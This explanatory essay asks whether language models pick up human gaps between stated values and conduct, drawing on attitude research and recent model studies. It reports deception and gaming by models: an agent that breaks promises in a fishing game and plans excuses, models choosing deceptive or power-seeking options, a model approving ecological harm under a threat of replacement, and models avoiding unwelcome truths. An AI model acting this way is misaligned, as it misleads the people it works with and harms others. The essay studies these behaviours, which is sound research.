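# Whether language models inherit human say-do gaps by imitating human text

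## What a say-do gap is, in people and in language models

A say-do gap is the difference between what someone says they value or intend and what they then do. In the best-known early study, published in 1934, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians, and recorded how hotels and restaurants received them. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same places asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 (92%) said no.

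Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Like people, they endorse values when asked but make choices in concrete situations that do not match those values. They may have learned this mismatch by imitating human writing. But they could also have picked it up in the later training that turns them into assistants, or they could only seem to have it because they are predicting, or recalling, how people behave.

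For a language model, "say" refers to the text it produces in reply to a direct question, and "do" refers to the option it picks or the task it carries out. These terms imply nothing about whether the model has a mind.

### How far people's words predict their conduct

Researchers still dispute what LaPiere's figures measure. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) recount an objection from 1973 that the clerk who gave the couple a room may not have been the person who answered the letter. LaPiere himself drew a lesson about questionnaires, writing that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*). In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue that later writers misread him on this point. They take a true attitude to be a tendency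 to act in a certain way, so in their view he found a discrepancy between that tendency and what a questionnaire picks up, not between attitude and conduct.

The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in 1963 and suggested that there may have been no inconsistency at all. Turning a couple away face to face is harder than writing "no" in a letter. On this view, a moderately prejudiced manager will refuse by letter but not in person, and only a strongly prejudiced one will do both. Ajzen and colleagues doubt that this explains every case. In a 2004 experiment by Ajzen and two others, some people agreed to give money to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical, then declined when the payment was real. Their attitudes to giving were no less favourable than those of the people who agreed both times.

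By the late 1960s researchers had run at least 45 studies that measured people's attitudes and then checked whether they behaved accordingly. In one of the first, from 1937, college students gave their views on cheating and then marked their own tests. Their views were almost unrelated to whether they cheated. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed these studies in 1969 and reported that correlations between attitudes and behavior are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero" (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). He came close to recommending that psychologists abandon the concept of an attitude.

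Much of that pessimism came from how the researchers had asked their questions. They tended to measure a broad attitude, such as one towards a trade union, and then look for one narrow act, such as attending a meeting. This kind of mismatch weakens even the link between intention and behaviour. Among managers in an exercise programme, the intention to exercise over the coming year correlated only .21 with how often they did the exercise the programme prescribed. People's answers predict their behaviour much better when they are asked about that specific behaviour. The meta-analyses of intentions that Ajzen and colleagues collect give average correlations between .45 and .62, and a 2002 pooling of such meta-analyses gives .53. A correlation of .53 is respectable for psychology, but it leaves about seven tenths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

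When an act does people credit or takes effort, the remaining gap is usually that they do less than they say. People who do not intend to exercise, use condoms or go for cancer screening rarely do so, but between 26% and 57% of those who do intend to do these things fail. In a 1965 study, female students said whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for use in improving race relations, and only about half of those who were very willing followed through. LaPiere's hoteliers, by contrast, behaved better than they said they would. Both studies concerned race, but the direction of the gap changed with the situation.

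The size of the gap also depends on circumstances. In one re-analysis, intentions correlated .60 with what people did a month later and .12 with what they did a year later. Among students who planned to study over the winter vacation, the correlation was .58 for those whose plans held steady for five weeks and .08 for those whose plans wavered. People who fail to act often say they forgot. Asking people when, where and how they will act had a medium-to-large effect on whether they reached their goals, 0.65 standard deviations across 94 samples. The review *Attitudes and behavior* concludes that attitudes and behavior are linked, but too loosely for a questionnaire to replace observing what people do.

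### How a model comes to have something to say

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text, including web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. Each poor guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. Nobody labels the conduct in the text as good or bad. But the text includes sermons and advice columns as well as news reports and novels, so predicting it requires some understanding of both how people talk about right conduct and how they behave. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add four more questions of the same sort, as if continuing a page of exam questions.

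Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer, and reward it for completing tasks. The resulting aligned model is the same network with adjusted weights. It answers in a fairly consistent voice, declines some requests and will describe its values if asked. "Aligned" here refers only to the stage of training and doesn't guarantee how the model behaves. Pretraining could pass on the human say-do gap through human text, and post-training could add a gap of its own or shrink the existing one.

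### Gaps that researchers have measured in models

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether the values a model endorses match the actions it picks. They took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as equality, loyalty, wealth and social power, and placed them in 132 scenarios, one for each pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics such as health, work and religion. For every value in every scenario, they had a model write one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, which makes 14,784 actions in all. In separate tasks, each tested model then rated how far it agreed with the value in that scenario and chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues worded each prompt in eight ways and averaged the answers so that the result would not depend on one phrasing.

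Shen and colleagues' tables cover seven models, though the text sometimes counts six. The stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14.25% to 19.22% of each model's 7,392 pairs of answers, with GPT-4o lowest and GPT-3.5-turbo highest. The headline scores look far worse because they use F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here reflects how well the two tasks agree on which values a model rejects. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179, while random answers would score about 0.3. Models accept some 70 to 80% of the values, so rejections are scarce and a modest number of mismatches lowers the score considerably. GPT-4o had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini and still scored lower, so the plain percentage is the safer figure.

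In a scenario about work in India, a model disagreed with the value of social power and then chose an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to deadlines. This is a say-do gap only if the action is correctly labeled as an expression of social power, rather than ordinary team leadership. Human annotators accepted most of the labels, judging 88% of a sample of 90 actions correct, but a model choosing between two prewritten sentences has little room to reject domination while still supporting deadlines for projects.

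Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions on moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other matters, put each to a model in ten paraphrases, and took the share of answers that favoured a principle as the model's stated preference. Then they put concrete versions to it, each with one detail changed, and counted how often its choices followed the same principle. They called this second share the revealed preference. The deviation is the absolute difference between the two shares:

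D = |Pr(principle given the concrete case) − Pr(principle in general)|

A model that backs a principle in nine of ten general answers and follows it in half of the concrete cases has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On reciprocity, GPT-4.1's deviation was 0.617. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, although it did take positions in the concrete cases.

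Some of these deviations are less serious than the numbers make them look. GPT-4.1 answered that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a driverless car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but would not have it swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation. Yet a person can accept one death to save five and reject two deaths to save five without contradicting themselves. The problem, as in Wicker's studies, is that a broad question is compared with a narrow act.

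In another case from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners. Playing Peter, it chose the very attractive woman over the better-paid one. Playing Kate, who had the same looks and salary as Peter, it chose the better-paid man. When asked for a reason, the model cited compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed. This case is harder to dismiss because the explanation is inconsistent with the choice. It is less clear whose inconsistency it is, since the general question was about people at large and the choices belonged to characters, the speakers or agents whose words and acts a model produces in a given context.

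Gu and colleagues expect models to inherit some of the gap, because a model that learns from text full of human inconsistency should diverge in similar ways. But they doubt that skewed training data is the whole explanation, and suggest that a model infers from each new context which principle applies. They didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the deviation is inherited from humans.

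Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that these choices were not actions. A trolley problem in a prompt is hypothetical, and the model faces no consequences for its answer, so in their view the experiment by Gu and colleagues did not test revealed preferences. Ajzen's scholarship experiment with people supports this view. The gap there was between hypothetical and real payments, so a researcher who treated the hypothetical answers as conduct would have missed it. By the same standard, most of what Shen and colleagues call actions are also statements about what someone would do.

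Wang and colleagues made 20 models from ten providers carry out the work they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, and then did it. Some tasks were tedious (sorting words alphabetically, converting numbers to Roman numerals) and some were creative (writing metaphors or crossword clues). At the same output length, models generally chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose between two questions, most of them from the website Quora, and answered the one they picked. All 20 models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. In the last experiment, the models chose between professional tasks and began work on one. Wang and colleagues cut these outputs off after 300 tokens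 (pieces of text) to save money, but the models had no information about this cutoff.

This is a better measure of conduct than a trolley problem, though the stakes are low, since it is hard to say what a model loses by converting 80 numbers instead of 40. It also covers only what models do, because Wang and colleagues did not separately ask them what they value. The models' aversion to unwelcome truths conflicts with the helpfulness and honesty that developers train for, but whether it conflicts with anything the models themselves state remains open. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models to compare and no human baseline. Two other teams report studying both sides of the gap. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agree almost perfectly with one another in the values they state, far more than people do, but often behave in ways that depart from those values.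 Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences directly and found only moderate coherence between them.

### Five quantities, and what would count as inheritance

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from comparing the wrong pair of things. LaPiere's hotels can serve to keep them apart.

| Quantity | In the hotel case |
|---|---|
| What people say | The replies to LaPiere's letter |
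| What people do | Whether the front desk gives the couple a room |
| What a model says it would do | Its answer when a user asks whether it would take the booking |
| What a model does | Whether it confirms the room when it is running the booking system |
| What a model predicts people will do | Its estimate of how many hotels will turn the couple away |

The human gap is the distance between the first two rows, and a model's own gap is the distance between the next two. A model's predictions about people are part of neither gap. A model could correctly predict that most hotels will say in writing that they would refuse a guest and then give that guest a room, while its own answer matches the bookings it makes. It might also be repeating results from memory rather than predicting, since textbooks cover both LaPiere's study and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most participants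 in the best-known version kept giving what they believed were severe electric shocks.

The studies above sometimes mix the rows. Gu and colleagues asked a general question about what people find attractive, then compared the answer with a choice that Peter or Kate had to make. Shen and colleagues wrote their actions in the first person, for speakers with families and religious groups. A model that picks one of these actions in a scenario about health in Nigeria may be choosing for itself, whatever that would mean, or guessing what a Nigerian parent would do.

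Even a cleanly measured gap in a model's own behaviour is evidence of inheritance only if it matches the human gap in direction and size and appears in the same circumstances. A mismatch alone proves very little, because almost any system that answers two differently worded questions will give some inconsistent answers. Wang and colleagues found that several of their models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, a bias that can produce inconsistent choices unrelated to any human weakness.

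If a model had absorbed the human pattern, its gaps should run in the same directions as people's. It should promise more than it delivers when an act is admirable but takes effort, and, like the hoteliers, it should treat a particular guest better than it says it would treat the guest's group. The counts from Shen and colleagues do not show one common direction. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that expresses it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing the value and choosing against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. Some of the 56 values are flattering to hold and others are not, so these totals don't show which model describes itself too favorably. They do make it hard to believe that all seven models took over one human gap unchanged.

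Comparing the size of the gap in people and models requires testing both on the same items. A 15% mismatch on forced choices cannot be compared with a correlation of .53 between intention and behavior, or with the finding that half of people who intend to exercise do not. If the gap were larger in models than in people, that would be as much evidence against simple copying as if it were smaller.

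Circumstance is the most demanding of the three, and probably the most useful. GPT-4o-mini's stated values and chosen actions agreed better in scenarios set in the United States (an F1 of 0.67) than in those set in the Philippines (0.47). If the model inherited that difference, Filipinos should act against their stated values more often than Americans do, but Shen and colleagues did not measure this. The difference may well come instead from a shortage of Philippine text in training. The causes of the human gap offer a sharper test. People fail to act on their intentions partly because time passes and they forget. A model that reads a promise and the occasion to keep it in the same prompt has had no time to forget. If it still broke the promise more often when the story put a year between the two, and less often when the character had settled on a time and a place, forgetting could not be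 the cause. The first explanation to check would then be that the model was imitating human writing about people who forget.

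## The view that models learn the gap from two kinds of human text

One explanation of the say-do gap in language models is that they learn it from two kinds of human text, without anyone having to train them to be inconsistent. Prescriptive text, such as advice columns, professional codes and sermons, tells readers how they should act. Descriptive text, such as news reports, memoirs and novels, tells them how somebody did act. A question about values resembles the opening of an advice column, so a model continues it with the ideals found in advice columns. A situation that calls for action resembles the middle of a story, so the model continues it with the sort of thing people do in stories.

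On this view, models learn the gap as a by-product of learning to predict text well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that a model's predictions depend on the values that guided the people who wrote its training text. Those people disagree with one another and contradict themselves. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) describes pretraining as exposure to conversations, debates, advice columns and banter, which leaves a model with a "chaotic blend of perspectives" and no core set of values. To predict such a mixture accurately, a model has to distinguish between kinds of text. It would predict novels badly if it continued every passage with the ideal, and sermons badly if it continued every passage with the usual lapse, and training corrects both errors.

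This suggests that models that predict text better should have clearer gaps, at least until they can tell the two kinds of text apart perfectly. Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the lowest mismatch rate in GPT-4o and the highest in the older GPT-3.5-turbo. But those two models also differ in their post-training, so the comparison is weak evidence against the view.

### The weighted sum

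The view fits into one line of probability:

P(answer | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(answer | context, k)

Here k is a kind of text. The first factor, the weight, is how strongly the context suggests that kind of text. The second is how likely the answer is within it. The probability of an answer is the product of these two factors, added up over all kinds of text.

Take a lost wallet, with numbers that are purely illustrative. Suppose that advice text favors returning the wallet 95% of the time, while people in stories return it 55% of the time. A direct question, such as whether one should return a wallet found in the street, puts 90% of the weight on advice:

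0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.91

A scene in which someone picks up a wallet on an empty railway platform puts only 20% of the weight on advice:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.63

So the model says "return" 91% of the time and returns the wallet 63% of the time. The gap of 28 points comes from two differences multiplied together, the difference between the weights and the difference between the kinds of text:

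(0.90 − 0.20) × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.28

If either difference is zero, the gap disappears. Advice and stories probably both have a bystander call an ambulance, so in that case the model should do as it says. The gap can also go the other way, with the model acting better than it talks. If people write harshly about a group of foreigners while stories show hotel clerks giving them rooms, the model will say it would turn them away but give them rooms when it acts as a clerk, as the hotels in LaPiere's study did. The model's gap is also smaller than the 40-point difference between the two kinds of text, because each context draws a little on the other kind.

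By Bayes' rule, the weight on advice grows with the share of advice in the training text and with how typical the context is of advice. The 90% and 20% above would follow if the corpus held equal amounts of advice and stories, the question were nine times as typical of advice as of stories, and the scene were four times as typical of stories as of advice. If the corpus held four times as much story text as advice, the weight on advice would fall to 69% for the question and about 6% for the scene. The model would then say "return" 83% of the time and do it 57% of the time. Both figures are lower than before, and the gap is slightly narrower, at about 25 points. So changing the training mixture should affect both what a model says and what it does.

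The equation alone is no evidence for the view, because it holds for any set of probabilities as long as the kinds of text cover everything and don't overlap. The view adds two claims that could be false. The first is that advice and recorded conduct differ on the matter at hand, which is often plausible. The second is that models draw on the two kinds of text in different proportions for questions and for action scenes. The wallet example makes this second claim look simpler than it is. A model running a hotel's booking system receives a list of software tools, some instructions from the hotel and a customer's request. That input looks more like a software manual or a customer service script than a novel, and manuals and scripts are prescriptive. None of the experiments described below measured the weights.

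A model could also inherit the gap from text in a second way, which the equation leaves out. A memoir about giving up drinking may contain both the vow and the relapse. From enough such memoirs, a model could learn that vows tend to fail, without mixing genres. If the gap comes from mixing genres, it should appear mainly between separate prompts, one that resembles advice and one that resembles a story. If it comes from whole stories of broken promises, it should also appear within a single conversation, after the model has written a promise.

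### What the training text holds

Developers seldom publish their training text, but the Dolma corpus is open. It has about 3 trillion tokens from web pages, news, books, encyclopedias and social media. Johnson, Ash and colleagues surveyed it in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). They drew about 51 million three-sentence passages and kept about 13 million, favoring those that looked like narrative. They then scored each passage on 12 features, such as how far the reader sees events through one character's eyes, how central conflict is, how firmly the passage is set in a time and place, and how many events it contains. People annotated about 400 passages to check the scoring.

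The sources differ in the way that the two-text view needs. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, score high on a character's point of view and on conflict, and low on being anchored in time. Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections are strong on point of view. Tutorials, the nearest thing in the comparison to prescriptive text, are concrete but low on most other features. (A tutorial prescribes how to fit a tap, of course, and has little to teach about honesty.)

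But each category is very mixed. Documents from a single source vary on average almost as much as the whole corpus does (0.96 of its standard deviation), and Reddit documents vary more (1.09). In a Reddit thread, for example, one person may confess to something and others may explain what he should have done. Ideals and conduct then appear a few lines apart in the same document, so context helps the model less in separating them.

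Narrative and descriptive text also differ. A parable is a narrative meant to prescribe, and a table of fraud statistics describes conduct without telling a story. Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative, so their data can't show what share of Dolma is narrative, and they did not test how any of this text affects a model. Their survey makes it plausible that models train on distinguishable kinds of text, but the proportions needed for the weighted sum are still unknown.

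Separately, descriptive text is a poor sample of what people do, because people write about what is unusual. In a 2013 paper on extracting common knowledge from text, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias and noted that "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed". Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested language models for the same bias in 2020. The models were better than raw word counts at estimating the frequency of ordinary things that people rarely mention, but they overestimated very rare events.

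For the wallet, this means that 55% is the rate at which people in stories return wallets. Newspapers may report a stranger who drives across a state to return a wallet or a thief who empties one, but nobody reports a person who hands one in at a ticket office. Suppose that 75% of real people return wallets and 95% say they would. The human gap is then 20 points, and the model's gap of 28 is larger even though the model has only imitated text. A model's gap can therefore differ in size from the human one and still be inherited. This makes the view hard to test, since almost any size of gap can be attributed to biased reporting unless someone measures the rates in the text itself.

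*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) comes close to measuring it. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues gave ten leading models a travel agent's tools and requests from users who were enthusiastic about a destination and never mentioned animal welfare. In each of 13 scenarios, the option that best matched the request involved exploiting animals. Choosing at random would have avoided such options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine were well below that.

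The models' choices varied widely between scenarios. They avoided the harmful option 83% of the time for swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, 2% for camel rides in Morocco and 1% for a marine park in Orlando. Brazilek and colleagues used search traffic, news articles and the wording of Wikipedia pages to estimate how much public attention the animal welfare concerns about each activity get. Models tended to avoid the harm more often when those concerns got more attention (a rank correlation of 0.58). This fits the idea that models act on what people write about, but the correlation is based on only 13 data points, and the researchers could not see any of the models' training text.

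They then replaced the neutral travel product with one whose brand valued "the people, animals, and places" that a trip affects. Avoidance rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The weighted sum can explain this rise, because the brand description makes the scene look more like ethical writing and so gives that writing more weight. But the researchers concede that a model that simply follows instructions would show the same rise.

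### Changing the text and watching the conduct

Correlations with public writing can't settle whether text causes conduct. Testing that requires changing the text, as Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did in *Social Priors*. They took 1,625 realistic scenarios of people using AI assistants, such as a researcher surveying a field, and had a model write news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about them. The model wrote four matched sets of about 12,000 documents each, which differed in the main motive they attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead by legitimate means, or just finishing the task. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each set.

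The copies came to endorse the view of people they had read, and they also acted differently. In a trust game, a model with $10 decides how much to send to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return some of it. The copy trained on exploitative users (the antisocial model) sent less to people than the copy trained on helpful ones (the prosocial model) when neither had any record of the partner's past behavior. The antisocial model had learned something specific to people, since after ten exchanges in which the partner had kept nearly everything, it sent a person $0.08 but sent a random device with the same record $7.19.

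The fishing experiment has more to do with say-do gaps. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the stock doubles every month up to that limit, so the lake survives if each agent takes 10 tons. Groups of the original model lasted the full 12 months. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one of the five agents with the antisocial model, none of the 15 groups did, and the lake was empty after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial model took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. It also made promises in the group discussions, and in 82% of the months after a promise it caught more than it had promised. In one run it privately planned to go slightly over the agreed limit because the excess "can be easily explained away".

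Text created this say-do gap. The documents only describe behavior and never tell anyone how to behave, so descriptive text is enough to change conduct. But the gap doesn't look like the one in the wallet example. The promise and the catch occur in the same simulation, so a shift from advice to stories is a strained explanation. The model seems to have learned from its documents to exploit people and mislead them about it. Learning from whole stories of broken promises explains this better than mixing genres does.

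The model may instead have learned to expect the worst of others and taken the fish before they could. A rational agent surrounded by cheats might do the same without imitating anyone. The distrust in the trust game supports this explanation. The planned excuses fit imitation better, although lying can be strategic too.

The models' statements did not determine their behavior, even when the same training shaped both. After ten generous exchanges with an AI user, the antisocial and prosocial models expected almost the same return on $10 ($14.9 and $15.2), but the antisocial model sent $3.7 and the prosocial model about $8.6. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, 64.4% of the model's answers endorsed the bleak account of users, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text alone. The figure was also 64.4% with a second antisocial corpus, from which the researchers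 had removed descriptions of how assistants behave. But the model sent a stranger $4.38 on average after training on the first corpus and $5.41 after training on the second.

Training on flattering descriptions of people did not reliably make the models behave better. When all five fishing agents were prosocial models, only 6 of 15 groups lasted the year, while all five groups of the original model did. Training on synthetic documents also made the models worse at following the game's format, which may partly explain the lower survival rate. Most of the main results held up in a second open model, OLMo, though the original OLMo also failed to sustain the fish in its lake.

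The two-text view places the cause of the gap in pretraining, the stage that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying what the text contained about AI systems. One model got ordinary web text, and one got text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, for example deceptive or power-seeking.

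The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. On questions from a separate source, for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AIs had no effect. Later training as an assistant did not erase the difference.

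Tice and colleagues define an "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it acts as a particular persona. This is close to the second factor in the weighted sum, with a persona in place of a kind of text. The experiment shows convincingly that a small share of pretraining text can change such a distribution a lot. It provides much less evidence about a gap between saying and doing, because choosing A or B in a scenario isn't an action by the standard that Wang and colleagues applied to trolley problems.

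The documents also fall on both sides of the divide. They describe what an AI did, but they also explain why it turned down the alternative, which is partly what a code of conduct does. In an appendix, the researchers compared these dense, article-like documents with stories in which an AI behaves admirably, including public-domain novels rewritten to contain a loyal AI companion. The stories worked much less well, the opposite of what one would expect if models took their conduct mainly from stories. This is only a hint, though, because the two sets differed in subject as well as form. The articles covered the same dangers as the test questions, while the stories mostly did not, and much of each story was plot and scenery.

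A third experiment tried to improve models' conduct by teaching them facts rather than values. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), Northen and Wang took 934 cases from scientific papers about how people, living systems and AI depend on each other, and had a model rewrite them as prose about decisions. They then continued pretraining five open models on a mixture that included these documents. They tested the models under rising pressure, from a neutral request up to a threat of being shut down, and counted decisions that did lasting harm. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made 70 such decisions in 300 before this training and none after it. On a test with fixed options, however, it still chose harm in 64% of the irreversible scenarios at the two highest levels of pressure.

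Their most telling test gave the model the role of a risk analyst who approves or declines development projects. The descriptions never named the ecological harm, so a coral bank appeared only as orange and white "bushes" that came up in a fishing net. Without pressure, the original model declined 99% of the bad projects, while the retrained one declined 74% and approved nearly all the rest with conditions. When the models were told that approved financing was the only measure of performance and that missing the target meant replacement, the original declined 16% and the retrained one 72%. In its memo on the trawler, the original model identified the bushes as probable coral, called the concern irrelevant to its mandate and approved the loan.

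The original model could therefore give the right answer, but did so only when that answer carried no penalty. Northen and Wang use the term "say-vs-do gap" for models of this kind in a companion paper, *Beyond the greenwash* (2026). The weighted sum fits the result if the threat shifts weight from writing about stewardship to stories about employees who have to meet a quota. But post-training teaches models to do what an operator asks, and that explains the approvals at least as well.

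Despite the paper's title, Northen and Wang did not train any models on ethical text, so they could not show that facts work better than values. They did train a smaller model on a control set of the same length and style with the ecology removed. On a test of finding options that benefit everyone, the original model scored 0.550, the model trained on the ecological text scored 0.825, and the model trained on the control set scored 0.425. This is good evidence that the content mattered, though it comes from one small model and 40 scenarios. Every result in the paper comes from a single training run, and the retrained analyst invented facts about cases more often than the original did.

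In the companion paper, Northen and Wang trained three copies of one model with increasing intensity on an earlier version of the corpus. All three resisted pressure much better than the original, but the most intensively trained copy resisted least of the three. On a scale where 0 means never choosing irreversible harm, the original scored 0.250, the lightest training 0.004 and the heaviest 0.086. If more text simply meant more influence, the heaviest training should have produced the lowest score. The heavier recipes also changed other things, including how many of the model's parameters training could change, so the amount of text is not the only possible explanation.

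### Whether advice stays out of conduct

None of these three experiments separates prescriptive from descriptive text. Kumar and colleagues varied the motives in purely descriptive documents, Tice and colleagues mixed description with reasons, and Northen and Wang compared facts about ecology with facts about other topics. Some smaller results come closer to doing so, and they count somewhat against the view.

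Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tried several ways of training it to behave well when it acts on its own with software tools. One method was to train on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. According to Anthropic, this reduced the rate of misaligned actions in its tests to zero, even though the chats contained only advice. The weighted sum would not predict this if the weights stayed fixed. In the wallet example, if all the advice favored returning the wallet and the stories stayed the same, the rate at which the model returns it would rise only from 63% to 64%. Either the training also changed the weights, so that the model now draws heavily on advice when it has to act, or advice and conduct are less separate in the model than they are under this view. Because the chats were in an assistant's voice, the result can't show how advice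 columns work in pretraining.

Anthropic also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The first is prescriptive text and the second is descriptive, which is close to the comparison needed here. *Teaching Claude why* reports that both improved behavior on tests very unlike the training text, but it presents this as a single lesson, so their separate effects are unclear.

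*Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that text evaluating or moralizing about a scenario shifted a model more than concrete, sensory descriptions of the same scenario did. The paper studied how models reason about animal welfare, so the finding bears more on what models say than on what they do. It is consistent with the two-text view, which expects moral text to have the most influence on what models say.

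Another study, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), tested whether changes in a model's survey answers carry over to its judgments of real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For the value of conformity, the survey answers changed but the judgments did not. The training descriptions of conformity emphasized restraint, deference and rule-following. When the researchers rewrote them in terms of action, the judgments moved in the intended direction in all three models. Rewriting self-direction, benevolence and universalism in terms of constraints weakened the carry-over. This suggests that whether prescriptive text affects conduct depends on whether it tells the reader what to do or what to refrain from, although the study measured judgments of other people's disputes, which may differ greatly from how a model acts.

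### The experiment that would separate them

A proper test would need two sets of documents about the same practice, one prescriptive and one descriptive, that researchers can make disagree with each other. An invented custom would work better than wallets, because every model has already been trained on thousands of opinions about wallets. For example, tenants in a fictional district might be expected to leave a week's firewood for the next tenant. The prescriptive documents would be housing guides, tenancy codes and letters of advice that never mention what any tenant did. The descriptive ones would be diaries, local news and short stories in which tenants move out and either leave firewood or don't, without praise or blame. As in *Social Priors*, each document would have a counterpart with the same people, houses and length.

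With two directions for each kind of text, there are four training sets. If the favorable text supports leaving firewood 90% of the time and the unfavorable text 10%, the weights from the wallet example give these predictions:

| Advice | Stories | Model says it would leave firewood | Model leaves firewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | Tenants leave it | 90% | 90% |
| In favor | Tenants don't | 82% | 26% |
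| Against | Tenants leave it | 18% | 74% |
| Against | Tenants don't | 10% | 10% |

The middle rows matter most. If the two-text view is right, the gap should open in one direction in the second row and in the opposite direction in the third. If the model's answers and conduct both followed the advice, descriptive text would not be the source of its conduct, and Anthropic's result with ethical advice would seem less unusual. If both followed the stories, the view would be wrong about what models say. A fifth copy, trained on neutral text of the same length, would show how much extra training alone changes the model's answers and conduct.

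The researchers would also have to measure the weights, which they could do by keeping a decision the same and changing its context. The same choice about firewood could appear in an advice column, a diary entry, and the log of a program that handles a tenant's move. If the view is right, the model's choice should shift between these contexts by an amount that the weights predict. As a further check, the researchers could ask the model what most tenants do, since a model that can predict people need not behave as they do. That possibility belongs to a rival account, in which the model produces characters and has no conduct of its own to be inconsistent with.

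None of this requires training a new model from scratch. Tice and colleagues found that their documents changed base models' behavior most when added at the very end of training, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Documents about well-behaved AIs then reduced bad choices to about 1%, and documents about badly behaved AIs raised them to about 73%. Base models are hard to test because they are poor at operating tools. Researchers could instead have the model fill in an order form for a departing tenant, with firewood listed at a price, and count how often it buys the firewood.

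## The view that predicting inconsistent people does not make a model inconsistent

A model could correctly predict that most departing tenants leave no firewood and still order some when it fills in the form itself. Likewise, a forecaster who correctly predicts that a third of people will break a promise has not thereby broken one. Several writers on language models conclude from this that the say-do gap in a model's output isn't the model's own, because the model predicts what many different people would write and the output contains their contradictions. If so, the weighted sum over kinds of text may describe that output correctly without showing that the model is inconsistent.

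### Predicting a mistake and making one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, distinguishes making human errors from predicting them, and argues that pretraining teaches a model to predict them. He gives the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make. She can play him, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as he is. Predicting text can even take more ability than writing it did. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Writing such a list takes only multiplication, but predicting it requires factoring each product. By this reasoning, a model that can predict exactly when a dieter will give in must understand dieters well, but need not share their weakness.

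One commenter replied that the post establishes less than its title claims, because it shows that the training task is prediction but leaves open what kind of thing the trained model is. The argument also needs another step before it applies to say-do gaps, because a model, unlike a forecaster, uses its predictions to write text. It draws each next word at random from them, so if it gives a character a 45% chance of breaking a promise, the character will break it in about 45 of every 100 continuations. The dispute is over who is breaking the promise in those continuations.

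Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a character played by a language model. Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing the user's words in a script that opens with a short description of the assistant. The model then continues the script as someone who fits the description might. The character isn't fixed in advance, so Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a prepared part. At any point a range of characters fits the conversation so far, each with some probability, and every new line narrows the range.

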